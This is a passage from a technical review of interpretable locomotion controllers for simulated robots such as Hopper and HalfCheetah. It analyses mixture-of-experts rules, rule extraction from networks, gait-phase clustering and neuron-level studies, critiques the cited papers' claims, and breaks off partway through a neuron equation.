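Vincze and colleagues call Swimmer the most difficult task for SMoSE. The difficulty probably comes from the discount factor, which they left at the usual 0.99. The Swimmer experts they interpret in detail therefore belong to a controller that barely swims.

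They also compared SMoSE with earlier readable controllers. Evolved programs scored about 1,150 on Hopper, which they read off another paper's plots. The closest score to SMoSE's was 2,005, from the mixture in Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*. That score was measured on a heavier Hopper in a different simulator, PyBullet, so it can't be compared directly with MuJoCo scores.

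### How each expert responds to tilt

The table lists the two largest terms in each expert's score, along with each torque's weight on torso tilt. A dash means the printed rule has no tilt term.

| Expert | Largest terms in its score | Thigh | Leg | Foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.3 × tilt, −5.6 × thigh angle | −9.7 | – | −4.5 |
| 2 | −12.5 × tilt, +12.2 × leg angle | −12.8 | −9.2 | −23.4 |
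| 3 | −5.6 × foot angle, +5.1 × tilt | −9.9 | −5.3 | – |
| 4 | +8.8 × thigh angle, +8.3 × leg angle | −10.1 | −3.4 | −13.1 |
| 5 | −9.0 × foot angle, −2.6 × height | −13.5 | −6.4 | −3.4 |
| 6 | −6.6 × thigh angle, −4.0 × leg angle | −12.1 | +2.6 | −12.1 |
| 7 | +6.3 × height, −5.0 × forward speed | −9.2 | – | −5.9 |
| 8 | −4.4 × thigh angle, −2.5 × vertical speed | −9.7 | – | −7.1 |

The thigh column is the clearest result in the whole controller. Under all eight experts, the motor between torso and thigh pushes against the tilt, and the strongest response is only about one and a half times the weakest. The router hardly matters for this joint because each expert learned a slightly different version of the same rule for keeping the torso upright.

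The response is also steep. If we ignore constants, the thigh torque reaches its limit of 1 at a tilt of 0.07 to 0.11 radians, or about 4 to 6 degrees. Hopper counts as fallen at 11 degrees, so the motor is at full torque for roughly the second half of the permitted range.

The experts differ in their rules for the leg and the foot. The leg's weight on tilt ranges from −9.2 to +2.6, and the foot's from zero to −23.4. In experts 2, 4 and 6, the foot also has a weight on the thigh angle that is nearly equal and opposite to its weight on tilt (22.8 and −23.4, for example), so the foot torque depends mostly on the difference between the two angles. If the two angles increase in opposite directions in the model, that difference is the thigh's lean from the vertical, and the foot is responding to the leg more than to the torso.

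### One step in numbers

Expert 5 has one of the simplest scores:

score of expert 5 = −2.6 × height + 2.1 × tilt − 9.0 × foot angle

Take an invented state at the top of a hop. The torso is 1.2 meters high, leans by 0.05 radians and moves forward at 2 meters per second. The thigh, leg and foot angles are −0.3, −0.4 and −0.7, and all other velocities are zero. The score is then −3.12 + 0.105 + 6.3, or about 3.29. Expert 3 comes next with 2.98, experts 8 and 1 have 1.3 and 1.2, and the rest are below zero. So expert 5 acts, with these rules:

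- thigh torque = −13.5 × tilt − 2.3 × tilt speed
- leg torque = −6.4 × tilt − 2.5 × thigh angle − 4.9 × leg angle − 2.1 × forward speed
- foot torque = −3.4 × tilt − 4.8 × foot angle

The table gives the results, along with two variations, one with twice the tilt and one with the torques that expert 3 would have chosen in the original state.

| Case | Thigh | Leg | Foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 5, tilt 0.05 | −0.68 | −1.81, cut to −1 | 3.19, cut to 1 |
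| Expert 5, tilt 0.10 | −1.35, cut to −1 | −2.13, cut to −1 | 3.02, cut to 1 |
| Expert 3, tilt 0.05 | −0.50 | −3.56, cut to −1 | 4.02, cut to 1 |

Doubling the tilt changes only the thigh torque. The leg and foot rules also contain tilt terms, but other terms have already driven both torques to their limits, so the tilt terms do nothing here. (SAC programs usually squeeze torques smoothly into the permitted range. That would turn −0.68 into −0.59 and barely affect the rest.)

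Switching to expert 3 makes little difference either. Its rules look quite unlike those of expert 5, but in this state the two would move the body almost identically. Comparing coefficients alone can therefore exaggerate how specialized the experts are.

### What the coefficients leave open

The printed rules are approximations. They have no constant terms, and the smallest coefficient in the Hopper rules is 2.1, which suggests that the paper dropped everything below about 2. That threshold is too high for velocities, because a weight of 1 on a tilt speed of 1 radian per second contributes as much torque as a weight of 10 on a tilt of 0.1 radians. Only expert 5 has a printed term that damps tilt speed, but the other seven may well have one that was dropped.

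The omissions also affect which expert acts. In the starting pose, expert 7 has the highest printed score because its height term contributes 7.9, while the other experts score about zero or less. Expert 7 would stay in control until the forward speed reached roughly 1.6 meters per second. But its printed torques are almost zero when the body stands straight, so the push for the first hop probably comes from terms the paper leaves out.

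Vincze and colleagues also assign purposes to the experts, but only some of these readings fit the coefficients. They say expert 5 balances the foot, and its score does rise when the foot angle is strongly negative, while its foot torque pushes that angle back toward zero. They suggest expert 1 acts when the tilt is positive, but the weight on tilt in its score is −9.3, so a positive tilt makes it less likely to act. They describe expert 4 as acting when the torso's height is negative. A run ends when the height falls to 0.7 meters, so that can't happen unless the training rescaled the observations.

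Their account of the jump is harder to judge because it depends on a constant that the paper doesn't report. Six of the eight foot rules have a positive weight on height, which they interpret as raising the tip of the foot on landing and kicking as the body rises. In expert 1 this weight is 5.2. Between heights of 1.1 and 1.4 meters, the height term grows from 5.7 to 7.3, far above the torque limit, so by itself it would hold the foot motor at full power. If the constant were −6.5, the torque would instead go from −0.8 to +0.8 over that range, and the explanation would make sense.

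The number of experts is also weak evidence about skills. The workload penalties favor spreading the work over eight experts even when one rule would do, which may be why the eight thigh rules are so alike. One could test this by giving every expert the average thigh response, −10.9 × tilt, and checking whether Hopper still hops. If it does, the differences between the thigh rules are not needed for hopping. These rules also come from the best of the trained Hopper controllers, and controllers trained from other seeds may divide the work differently.

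### Three experts that could not learn alone

The experts of Akrour and colleagues are even simpler. Each one consists of a recorded state of the body, called a prototype, and one fixed action. The controller blends the actions according to how close the current state is to each prototype:

action = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …) / (1 + w₁ + w₂ + …)

with wᵢ = cᵢ × exp(−τ × distanceᵢ²)

Here cᵢ is a learned weight and τ sets how quickly an expert's influence fades with distance. The 1 in the denominator represents a default action of zero torque, which dominates in states far from every prototype. If a landing prototype has w = 3, a push-off prototype has w = 1 and the other weights are negligible, the controller applies three fifths of the landing action plus one fifth of the push-off action.

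A Hopper trained with ten such experts relied on three of them for its gait. One produced a short burst that launched the body. Another then turned the ankle so that the foot was parallel to the floor. The third handled the landing and was active longest, because this Hopper spends most of its time in the air. To see what each expert did, the researchers placed the body in that expert's prototype state and applied the expert's action for five steps.

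When training began with only three experts, however, the robot never learned to hop and at best stayed upright. The other seven experts helped during learning in a way that the finished gait no longer shows, perhaps by giving the algorithm more places to try out actions before it had found useful prototypes. The sequence of push-off, ankle turn and landing is therefore a fair description of the finished movement, but not of how the robot learned it.

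Despite this failure, a three-part Hopper controller can be learned in some settings. SMoSE scored 2,358 with three experts from the start, though on a lighter body and with linear rules in place of fixed actions. An algorithm may fail to find a good controller even when three parts are enough to represent one.

The choice of prototypes also involves a trade-off between performance and interpretability. Akrour and colleagues chose prototypes only from states that the body had actually visited, but they also tried letting standard algorithms adjust them freely. With extra pressure to keep exploring, at least one of those algorithms beat the original method on every task. However, the adjusted prototypes included states in which the body collided with itself, and the researchers could no longer relate the experts to the gait.

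### Replace the network or explain it?

Both groups argue that a readable controller should replace the network, because a simple copy only approximates the original and its errors grow as it runs. Akrour and colleagues add that a simple controller may need a completely different strategy, such as crawling instead of running, and that only training it on the task itself will find that strategy. Vincze and colleagues also worry that an explanation fitted afterward can persuade people that a network's actions have a sound basis when they don't.

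A controller that replaces a trained network doesn't show how that network works, so SMoSE's thigh rules are only a hypothesis, still to be tested, about how a trained network balances a Hopper. The replacement can also perform worse. On HalfCheetah, the large network scored 11,810 and SMoSE scored 7,310. Even simple rules can be misread, and the SMoSE paper gets the sign of a term in its own controller wrong.

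A recent attempt at replacement has a language model write part of the controller. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) asked the model for a short Python program that turns the observation and the time into named features, such as body posture, the difference between limbs or a sine wave. They then used augmented random search to fit a matrix that maps those features to torques. The language model wrote several sets of features for each task, and the researchers kept the fitted controller that performed best.

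| Task | Return | Distance in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,155 | 1.46 m |
| Walker2D | 1,389 | 3.12 m |
| HalfCheetah | 3,959 | 212.55 m |
| Swimmer | 321 | 12.83 m |

The Hopper hardly moves. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all of its return is the bonus for staying upright. Mania and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the bonus out during training. A readable program does not help explain hopping if the search produced a controller that only stands.

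HalfCheetah and Swimmer do travel, and their fitted weights are more informative. The search could use both timing signals and the state of the body, and it gave the larger weights to the state. The features are normalized, so the sizes of the weights can be roughly compared. The weights show which solution this search found, but not that the task requires feedback from the state. The sine-wave controller of Raffin and colleagues scored higher on Swimmer (356) while sensing only the joints.

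### Extracting rules from a given network

Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, took the other side and extracted rules from networks that already existed. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the network and record the states it visits.
2. Group similar states, so that common ones don't dominate, and create new states near each group by adding a little noise.
3. Ask the network for its action in each of these states.
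4. Split the states in two wherever a weighted sum of observations crosses a threshold, choosing the split that lets a linear rule on each side match the actions best. Repeat within each part.
5. Merge neighboring regions that can share a rule, and delete terms that hardly matter.
6. Let the copy control the body, add the states where it disagrees strongly with the network, and fit again.

Like SMoSE, the result has regions with a linear rule in each, but it describes a particular network. For Hopper, a copy with only two regions and about 50 numbers kept 72 percent of the network's return. Allowing up to four levels of splits raised this to about 90 percent, with some 700 numbers. This suggests that, as far as return is concerned, these Hopper networks compute something roughly like a few linear rules. But at 700 numbers, the copy is larger than SMoSE's whole controller and not obviously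 easier to read. When Lopez-Miguel and colleagues asked six language models whether this kind of copy or an ordinary decision tree was clearer, the verdicts on Hopper were evenly split.

Extracted rules can also reveal weaknesses in the original network. On Swimmer, the return rose by up to 4.2 percent when the researchers flipped the sign of some observations in a rule's condition and forced the network to follow the altered rule. They take this as a sign that the network had not fully learned the body's left-right symmetry. But a true mirror image would reverse all the sideways angles and the torques as well, so the gain shows that better actions existed in those states but does not clearly show that symmetry was the reason.

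### Why an accurate copy can fall

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with an ordinary decision tree, which outputs fixed torques in each region, and with two older rule-learning methods, Cubist and RuleFit. Each table cell shows the average squared error of the copy's actions, followed by the copy's return as a share of the network's.

| Copy | Swimmer | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
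| ORCAID | 0.059, 90% | 0.051, 78% | 0.051, 89% |
| Cubist | 0.036, 101% | 0.042, 85% | 0.046, 86% |
| RuleFit | 0.065, 87% | 0.081, 46% | 0.077, 85% |
| Decision tree | 0.058, 95% | 0.072, 47% | 0.056, 17% |

On Hopper, the tree matched the network's actions almost as well as ORCAID did and much better than RuleFit, yet it kept only 17 percent of the return. On Swimmer, the tree had nearly the same error but kept 95 percent. Ranking the Hopper copies only by the accuracy of single actions would have given the wrong order.

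The factor λ, by which a tilt error grows or shrinks, helps explain this. Here it applies to each control step rather than each hop, and the copy's imperfect torques add a small error ε every time:

next error = λ × current error + ε

With ε at 0.001 radians, the outcome depends almost entirely on λ.

| λ | What happens to the tilt |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | levels off at ε / (1 − λ) = 0.05 radians, well within the limit |
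| 1 | reaches the limit of 0.2 after 200 steps |
| 1.02 | passes the limit after 82 steps, or about two thirds of a second |

λ stays below 1 largely because the torques change when the torso tilts. A decision tree's torques are constant within each region, so the tilt can grow without any change in torque until it crosses the next boundary. A tree can match the original torques closely on average and still lack this response, so its average error is a poor measure of how it handles tilt. ORCAID, Cubist and RuleFit include linear terms that respond to small changes, and all three kept at least 85 percent of the return on Hopper. The small trees of Kohler and colleagues probably failed on Hopper because they lacked this response.

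A fall loses the reward from every remaining step, so a mistake can lose more in a longer run. Akrour and colleagues cite a result that differences between a copy and its original can compound with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a copy makes a fatal mistake once in 10,000 steps on average. The chance that it has already fallen by step t is about t/10,000, so over a run of 1,000 steps it loses about 50 steps' worth of reward on average. Over 2,000 steps it loses nearly 200, roughly four times as much for a run twice as long.

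Letting the copy control the body during fitting, as in ORCAID's last step, reduces the problem. On Swimmer, a copy with two levels of splits kept 90 percent of the return with this step and 72 percent without it. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) suggests another remedy for when the network can no longer be queried. The method gives more weight to the actions that matter most for future reward, so a simple copy uses its limited capacity on those. It was tested on classic control problems and financial trading, not on MuJoCo. On Hopper, it would presumably favor the actions around landing.

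Greater accuracy may not help either beyond a certain point. When Lopez-Miguel and colleagues increased the depth of ORCAID's Hopper copies from four levels of splits to eight, the action error fell from 0.051 to 0.039, but the return stayed at 88 to 90 percent. The returns don't show whether the larger copies balance in the same way as the network. One could test this by tilting the torso by a degree at several points in the stride and comparing how the thigh torque changes in the copy and in the original.

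## Gait phases in HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Ant

SMoSE and ORCAID both divide a controller's work according to the values of its observations. The work can also be divided by time, because a running body repeats the same landing, push-off and flight, and the controller may follow a different simple rule in each phase. Yasui and colleagues looked for such phases in their HalfCheetah network, which averaged a return of 9,668 and ran at roughly 10 meters per second. Their recordings clearly show phases in the motion. They also conclude that the network has acquired these phases internally, which is much harder to establish.

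### From recorded states to phases

The method uses no information about when the feet touch the ground. It works as follows:

1. Run the trained controller five times for 1,000 steps and record the 17 observations at each step.
2. Place the 5,000 recorded states on a flat map with UMAP, a method that keeps similar states close together.
3. Group the points on the map into K clusters, for every K from 2 to 20.
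4. Choose the K for which the current cluster best predicts the next one.
5. Fit a simple surrogate model to the controller's torques in each cluster.

UMAP links each state to its 15 nearest neighbors, with weaker links to more distant ones. It then arranges the points so that closeness on the map matches link strength. Ward's method clusters the points by starting with each as its own cluster and repeatedly merging the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters. Neither method uses the order of the states. Time is used only in step 4, to choose among 19 finished groupings.

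The measure of predictability in step 4 is transition entropy. For cluster i it is

Hᵢ = −sum over j of pᵢⱼ × ln pᵢⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is the share of steps in cluster i that lead to cluster j. The result is in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. It is 0 if the next cluster is always the same and 0.69 if two clusters are equally likely to come next. The algorithm averages Hᵢ over all clusters, weighted by their size, and keeps the K with the lowest average.

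The table describes each of HalfCheetah's ten clusters, which Yasui and colleagues call phases. The entropies are calculated from the paper's transition counts, and R² measures how well the surrogate fits.

| Phase | What the body does | Steps | Most common next phase | Entropy | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | in the air, limbs extended | 764 | 1 (74%) | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 1 | lands on the front leg | 622 | 2 (98%) | 0.11 | 0.61 |
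| 2 | pulls the rear leg in | 645 | 3 (95%) | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| 3 | pulls the rear leg in further | 621 | 4 (98%) | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| 4 | leans back | 615 | 5 (87%) | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| 5 | rises into the air | 546 | 0 (51%) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 6 | in the air, leaning further back | 260 | 7 (79%) | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 7 | lands on the rear leg or both legs | 251 | 8 (almost 100%) | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| 8 | rises | 324 | 9 (92%) | 0.28 | 0.85 |
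| 9 | rises further | 352 | 0 (76%) | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Phase 5 is the least predictable, with an entropy of 0.87 nats. Of its 546 steps, 276 lead to phase 0 and 244 to phase 6, contributing 0.345 and 0.360 nats. Another 25 steps lead elsewhere or stay in phase 5, and they add 0.161 nats. In phase 7, 250 of 251 steps lead to phase 8, so the entropy is only 0.03 nats.

HalfCheetah has a short cycle, 0–1–2–3–4–5–0, and a long one that continues from phase 5 through phases 6 to 9 before returning to 0. In the long cycle, the body leans further back after take-off, lands a second time and jumps again.

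The gait is somewhat less regular than these two loops. Phase 0 has an entropy of 0.80, nearly as high as phase 5's, mainly because the body often stays in it for a second step. In 77 cases, HalfCheetah also skipped phase 5 and went straight from phase 4 to phase 0. The weighted average entropy is 0.42 nats, equivalent to about 1.5 equally likely options.

### An additive model for each phase

The surrogate in step 5 is an explainable boosting machine, or EBM. It predicts one torque as a sum of separate contributions, one per observation:

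torque = b + f₁(observation 1) + f₂(observation 2) + … + f₁₇(observation 17)

Each f is a curve of any shape, stored as a lookup table. According to InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* page, the algorithm cycles through the observations, improving one curve at a time by a very small amount. When two observations rise and fall together, this prevents their shared effect from being assigned entirely to the one fitted first. EBMs can also include terms for pairs of observations, but Yasui and colleagues' formula has none.

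To interpret the models, Yasui and colleagues averaged the absolute size of each contribution over all the steps in a phase. In phase 0, while the body is in the air, the torques depended mostly on the torso's height and vertical speed and on the thigh angles, which makes sense for a controller preparing to land. In phase 2, after the front leg has landed, the speeds of the torso's rotation and the rear thigh strongly influenced the front foot. They interpret this as the front leg keeping the body from tipping.

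These averages leave out the constant b. Each phase covers nearly the same moment of the stride, so b is close to the average torque at that moment, and the curves describe only how the torque changes from one stride to another. In order, the constants for phases 0 to 5 form something close to a fixed schedule of torques for one stride. That schedule might account for most of the coordination, in which case the influences the paper discusses would be corrections to it. Replaying the constants without the curves would show how far the body can move on the schedule alone.

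An R² of 0.61 means the surrogate explains 61 percent of the variance in the torques. Yasui and colleagues attribute the weak fit in phase 1 to impact forces at landing, which a smooth additive model can't fit. But the surrogate predicts the network's torques, and the network receives no contact forces. The fit could also be weak because the torque depends on combinations of observations, such as height together with leg angle, or because it reaches its limits, since a sum of separate curves captures neither effect well.

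They argue that the surrogates don't need to reproduce the torques exactly as long as they identify the right influences. Letting the surrogates control the body can test part of this claim. Acero and Li (2024) did this with a simulated A1 robot in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*. They fitted a separate set of EBMs to each of four gaits, without dividing the stride into phases. During fitting, the EBMs and the original network took turns controlling the robot, with the EBMs gradually taking over more of the steps.

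The EBMs reached an R² of 0.96 to 0.99 and controlled the robot on their own for whole episodes, with rewards close to the network's or slightly above. Acero and Li also fitted short formulas, which reached an R² of 0.66 to 0.73. On their own, these formulas couldn't sustain more than a couple of gait cycles.

Six of the ten HalfCheetah phases have an R² below 0.73. These values aren't directly comparable with the A1's, because the A1's inputs included a signal for the current stage of the gait and the previous action, which often makes the next action easy to predict. HalfCheetah also has no rule that ends a run after a fall, so an inaccurate surrogate might keep going. Still, the comparison is a good reason to test the HalfCheetah surrogates in closed loop before relying on them.

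### Does pitch speed decide the branch?

Phase 5 can lead to either phase 6 or phase 0, and Yasui and colleagues conclude that the controller switches between the two cycles according to the torso's pitch speed (how fast it rotates). They divided the steps in phase 5 by which phase came next and fitted separate EBMs to the two groups. In both groups, the torso angle and the front thigh angle influenced the torques at the back shin and front foot. The torso's pitch speed contributed much more in the steps that led to phase 6 than in those that led to phase 0.

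Pitch speed may well matter here, but the comparison doesn't show that it determines which phase comes next, because both EBMs predict only torques. A more direct test would be to predict the next phase from the state in phase 5 and check whether pitch speed separates the two groups.

A larger average contribution also doesn't imply a different rule. Take an invented controller that always adds 0.2 × pitch speed to a torque, where pitch speed is measured from its average:

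| Next phase | Typical size of pitch speed (rad/s) | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.6 |

The contribution triples because the body rotates faster in one group, while the controller follows exactly the same rule in both.

Another possible explanation is physical. In phase 5 the body is leaving the ground, and once it is in the air, joint torques can move the limbs relative to the torso but can't change the body's total angular momentum. If the body takes off with too much backward rotation, it may end up in phase 6 almost whatever the controller does. Yasui and colleagues describe phases 6 to 9 as what happens when the body fails to return from phase 5 to phase 0. The transition counts would be the same whether the controller was recovering from a failed take-off or choosing between two cycles.

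They present the result as an advantage of analyzing phases separately, since averaging over the whole run would dilute a brief influence. The general point is sound, and phase 5 makes up only 11 percent of the steps. But they also say that pitch speed matters little in the other phases, although in their own models it strongly influences the front foot in phase 2 and the front shin in phase 4.

Such findings can also depend on the choice of surrogate. Acero and Li fitted a second type of model to the same gaits, and it ranked the observations differently from the EBMs. The two groups contain only 244 and 276 steps, so it is worth checking whether the difference in pitch speed also appears with another surrogate.

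A simulator allows a much better test, because one can restart the body from any recorded state. Take a state in phase 5 that normally leads to phase 0, and change pitch speed in two ways:

- Give the controller a false reading of pitch speed, typical of steps that lead to phase 6, and leave the body as it is. If the body now goes to phase 6, the controller's response to pitch speed is enough to cause the switch.
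- Change how fast the body actually rotates, and give the controller the old reading. If the body now goes to phase 6, its momentum is enough without any response from the controller.

Each change would have to last only one control step, because phase 5 is about that long. Repeating the test from many saved states would show how often each cause is sufficient.

### Why the method failed on Walker2D and Ant

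Two months later, Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026) reported in *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* that the method did not find consistent phases on Walker2D or Ant. They gave two reasons. Clustering by state alone may put steps with similar postures in the same phase even when their consequences differ. Transition entropy also counts staying in a phase as a predictable transition, so it favors large phases where the body stays for a long time.

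For example, suppose the body stays in a phase on 99 percent of steps and otherwise moves to one of two other phases at random. The entropy is only 0.06 nats, even though the body's next phase is unpredictable when it leaves. The entropy is higher, at 0.33 nats, for a phase that the body leaves at every step, with 90 percent of exits going to the same phase.

The second study therefore changed both the data and the score. Each point now describes the current observation and action and the next observation and action, after rescaling. For HalfCheetah and Walker2D that makes 46 numbers per point, and for Ant 226. The new score for a phase is

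(share of steps that leave the phase) × (share of all steps that go to the most common other phase)

The score for a whole grouping is the average over phases, weighted by size. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the body leaves each phase after one step and always moves from it to the same next phase. Adding clusters usually raises the score, so the algorithm rescales both the score and the number of clusters, K, to run from 0 to 1, and picks the K for which the rescaled score exceeds the rescaled K by the most.

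The researchers also measured how closely the transitions follow a ring on the UMAP map. For each transition, they took the sine of the angle between the line from the map's center to the current point and the line from there to the next point, with opposite signs for clockwise and counterclockwise movement. The ring measure is the absolute value of the average sine. Random movement gives a value near 0, and six phases at the corners of a regular hexagon give 0.87.

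The table shows averages over ten seeds, with the reported spread after each one.

| | Ant | HalfCheetah | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phases, old method | 6.0 ± 0.0 | 8.0 ± 1.8 | 6.3 ± 0.9 |
| Phases, new method | 10.3 ± 1.9 | 7.7 ± 2.0 | 12.3 ± 5.3 |
| Ring measure, old | 0.371 ± 0.146 | 0.614 ± 0.206 | 0.403 ± 0.256 |
| Ring measure, new | 0.670 ± 0.292 | 0.756 ± 0.191 | 0.476 ± 0.209 |
| Transition score, old | 0.174 ± 0.031 | 0.775 ± 0.099 | 0.007 ± 0.007 |
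| Transition score, new | 0.462 ± 0.062 | 0.846 ± 0.054 | 0.023 ± 0.025 |

Ant improved most, and its transition score rose by far more than the spread. On Walker2D, the ring measure rose by 0.073 but varied by more than 0.2 between seeds, so the improvement isn't clear. Walker2D's transition score tripled but remained very low, with a spread larger than the average. The number of phases also varied widely. Even on HalfCheetah, the old method found eight phases on average, so the ten in the first study aren't a fixed property of the gait.

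The paper doesn't specify what the ten seeds vary. It describes one pre-trained controller per body, so the seeds may affect only UMAP, which also involves randomness. In that case, the spreads measure how stable the analysis is, but not whether another controller for the same body would have similar phases.

Some of the improvement follows from the new method's design. The researchers choose K for it using the same transition score they use to compare the two methods. Each point also contains the next observation and action, which form the first half of the following point. A step's cluster therefore depends partly on the next step, which makes the next cluster easier to predict.

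The two changes had different effects when tested separately. On Ant, the extra data alone raised the ring measure from 0.371 to 0.645, but the new score alone raised it only to 0.390. On Walker2D, the extra data hardly changed the transition score (0.007 to 0.008), while choosing K with the new score raised it to 0.018.

### The effect of the control step

Walker2D's score of 0.023 looks like evidence of a disorderly gait, but much of the gap to HalfCheetah may come from the length of the control step. Suppose the body stays in each phase for L steps on average, and a share q of its exits go to the most common next phase. The share of steps that leave the phase is then 1/L, and the share that go to the most common next phase is q/L. The transition score is their product:

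score = q / L²

The score falls with the square of the number of steps spent in each phase, even if the order of phases never varies. The controller chooses new torques every 0.05 seconds in HalfCheetah and Ant, and every 0.008 seconds in Walker2D. A phase of the same duration therefore takes 6.25 times as many steps in Walker2D, which by itself lowers the score by a factor of 39. The last two columns show how long each phase would last if the order were perfect (q = 1) and all phases were equally long.

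| Body | Control step | Score | Steps per phase | Seconds per phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.05 s | 0.846 | 1.1 | 0.054 |
| Ant | 0.05 s | 0.462 | 1.5 | 0.074 |
| Walker2D | 0.008 s | 0.023 | 6.6 | 0.053 |

Walker2D's score is consistent with phases in perfect order that last as long as HalfCheetah's, but it is equally consistent with shorter phases in a less regular order, because the score doesn't separate the regularity of the order (q) from phase length (L). The limit of 20 clusters also makes a high score nearly impossible on Walker2D. If a stride takes half a second, or about 62 steps, 20 equal phases would last about three steps each, and the score could not exceed about 0.1. Reporting q alone, or recording Walker2D only every sixth step, would make the bodies comparable.

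In the images of Walker2D's phases, one leg drags behind almost like a rod while the other pulls in, kicks out and lands. The phases therefore describe the cycle of one working leg, not two legs alternating between stance and swing. The friction difference in older versions of the task can't explain the limp, because these controllers ran in version 5.

In Ant's phases, the legs extend and contract and the body's weight shifts. Most of Ant's observations are contact forces, so the clusters may reflect ground contact more than posture. Clustering again without the contact forces would show how much the phases depend on them.

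### Phases in the motion and phases in the network

Both studies clustered observations, and the second also included actions, but neither recorded the network's hidden units. Any body that repeats a movement passes through similar states in a similar order, whatever controls it. A HalfCheetah driven by sine waves, with no feedback from its torso, should therefore also show phases. So should one controlled by a linear rule, even though the rule applies the same gain matrix at every moment and has no separate phases itself.

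On HalfCheetah, each phase also lasts hardly longer than the interval between recordings. In the first study, only 244 of the 5,000 steps stayed in the same phase, so an average visit lasted 1.05 steps, or about 0.05 seconds. The short cycle takes about six steps and the long one about ten, so "phase 3" is roughly the fourth recording in the stride. The second paper acknowledges that each HalfCheetah phase is roughly a single step. In biomechanics, stance and swing are longer parts of a stride, and the ten clusters don't show that the controller treats any such part as a unit.

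It's also unclear what it would mean for this network to have a phase inside it. The network has no memory, so nothing carries over from one timestep to the next except through the body, and the network can't store its current phase the way a program stores its current line. But its response to small changes in input can differ between parts of the stride. If it has phases in this sense, its gain matrix, from the linear rules discussed earlier, would stay nearly constant within each phase and change sharply at the border.

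An earlier paper, *Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016), clustered the internal activity of networks that played Breakout and Pacman. It recorded 120,000 game states along with the activity of the 512 units in the last hidden layer. It then mapped this activity in two dimensions, grouped it into 20 clusters with a method that takes neighboring time steps into account, and chose the grouping with the lowest transition entropy. The HalfCheetah study uses nearly the same criterion but applies it to the body's states. Clustering the HalfCheetah network's hidden activity would be useful but not conclusive, because activity calculated from a repeating state will repeat too.

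Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) came closer to the relevant measurement in *Mind the Phase*. They trained controllers for a simulated Spot, a four-legged robot, and calculated the network's gain matrix at many states. They averaged these matrices separately over states with at most one foot on the ground (mostly swing) and states with at least three (mostly stance). They then computed the effective rank of each average, which is roughly the number of independent ways the actions respond to the observations. The effective rank can't exceed 12 because there are 12 actions.

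The effective rank was only 0.11 higher in swing than in stance in plain networks, but 1.36 higher in SimBa networks, which add normalization and shortcut connections between layers. Over all states together, the two designs had almost the same effective rank, at 9.85 and 9.77. Robots with either kind of network clearly have a swing and a stance, so networks can respond differently even when the phases of motion are similar.

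Plain networks may still respond to the phase despite the small difference in rank, since two gain matrices can have the same rank and completely different entries. The stance group also included states in which the robot was standing still, so some of the SimBa result may reflect standing versus walking. When Tommaselli and colleagues doubled the number of times PPO reused each batch of experience, the plain networks also developed a difference between swing and stance, so the effect depends on training as well as network design.

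The same idea would work at a finer scale for HalfCheetah. If the network uses ReLU units, as TD3 networks usually do, the pattern of active and inactive units identifies which linear rule applies. Cohan and colleagues found that trained HalfCheetah controllers return to some of the same patterns, which they attribute to the cyclic gait. One could check whether the patterns and gain matrices change most at the borders between gait phases.

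HalfCheetah moves about half a meter between control steps, so consecutive observations are too far apart to locate a phase border. But the simulator calculates the body's state every 0.01 seconds, five times per control step. Feeding these intermediate states to the network, without applying the resulting torques, would show how the gain matrix changes through the stride. The comparison should account for the distance between states, because the gain matrix can also change gradually as the state changes. Sharp changes at the phase borders would support the claim of Yasui and colleagues, and a steady drift would count against it.

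Repeating the measurements on a linear controller and on the sine-wave controller would show which results come from repeating motion alone. If clustering finds equally clear phases in all three controllers, but only the network's gain matrix changes in steps, then the network's phases are real, and the evidence for them is the gain matrix rather than the clustering.

A causal intervention is still needed to show that the network uses the distinction between phases, because neither a successful probe nor activity that follows the gait phase shows this. One could pick out hidden units that are active mainly in phase 2, silence them only during that phase, and predict which torques will change and how the next landing will differ. As a control, one could silence equally active units that don't follow the phase.

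## Single neurons: reading them in HalfCheetah and stimulating them in Ant and Cassie

Yasui and colleagues found phases in the body's movement without looking inside the network, but other researchers have examined individual units. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, recorded neurons in HalfCheetah controllers and described what each one responds to. Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, set units to new values in Ant, the two-legged robot Cassie and several other simulated robots, and watched how the body moved. Recording shows what a unit responds to and stimulation shows what it can cause, but neither method alone shows what the unit does in normal running.

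### Ten neurons instead of 512

A common HalfCheetah network has 512 hidden units, too many to inspect one by one. Wang and colleagues therefore built controllers with a narrow final stage. A layer of 256 units turns the 17 observations into features, 20 units condense them, and ten neurons set the six torques. They tried six designs for this final stage and trained each with PPO for up to 12 million steps, using five random seeds.

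One design is an ordinary feed-forward network. The other five have memory, so their neurons can respond to earlier steps as well as the current observation. Wang and colleagues focus mostly on the neural circuit policy (NCP), a sparse network loosely modeled on the nervous system of the roundworm, with the same division into sensory neurons, interneurons, command neurons and motor neurons. Unlike the worm circuit in the Swimmer, the NCP doesn't copy particular neurons, and its weights have no meaning before training. They try to explain its ten command neurons.

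The state x of each NCP neuron changes according to

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) × x + f × A

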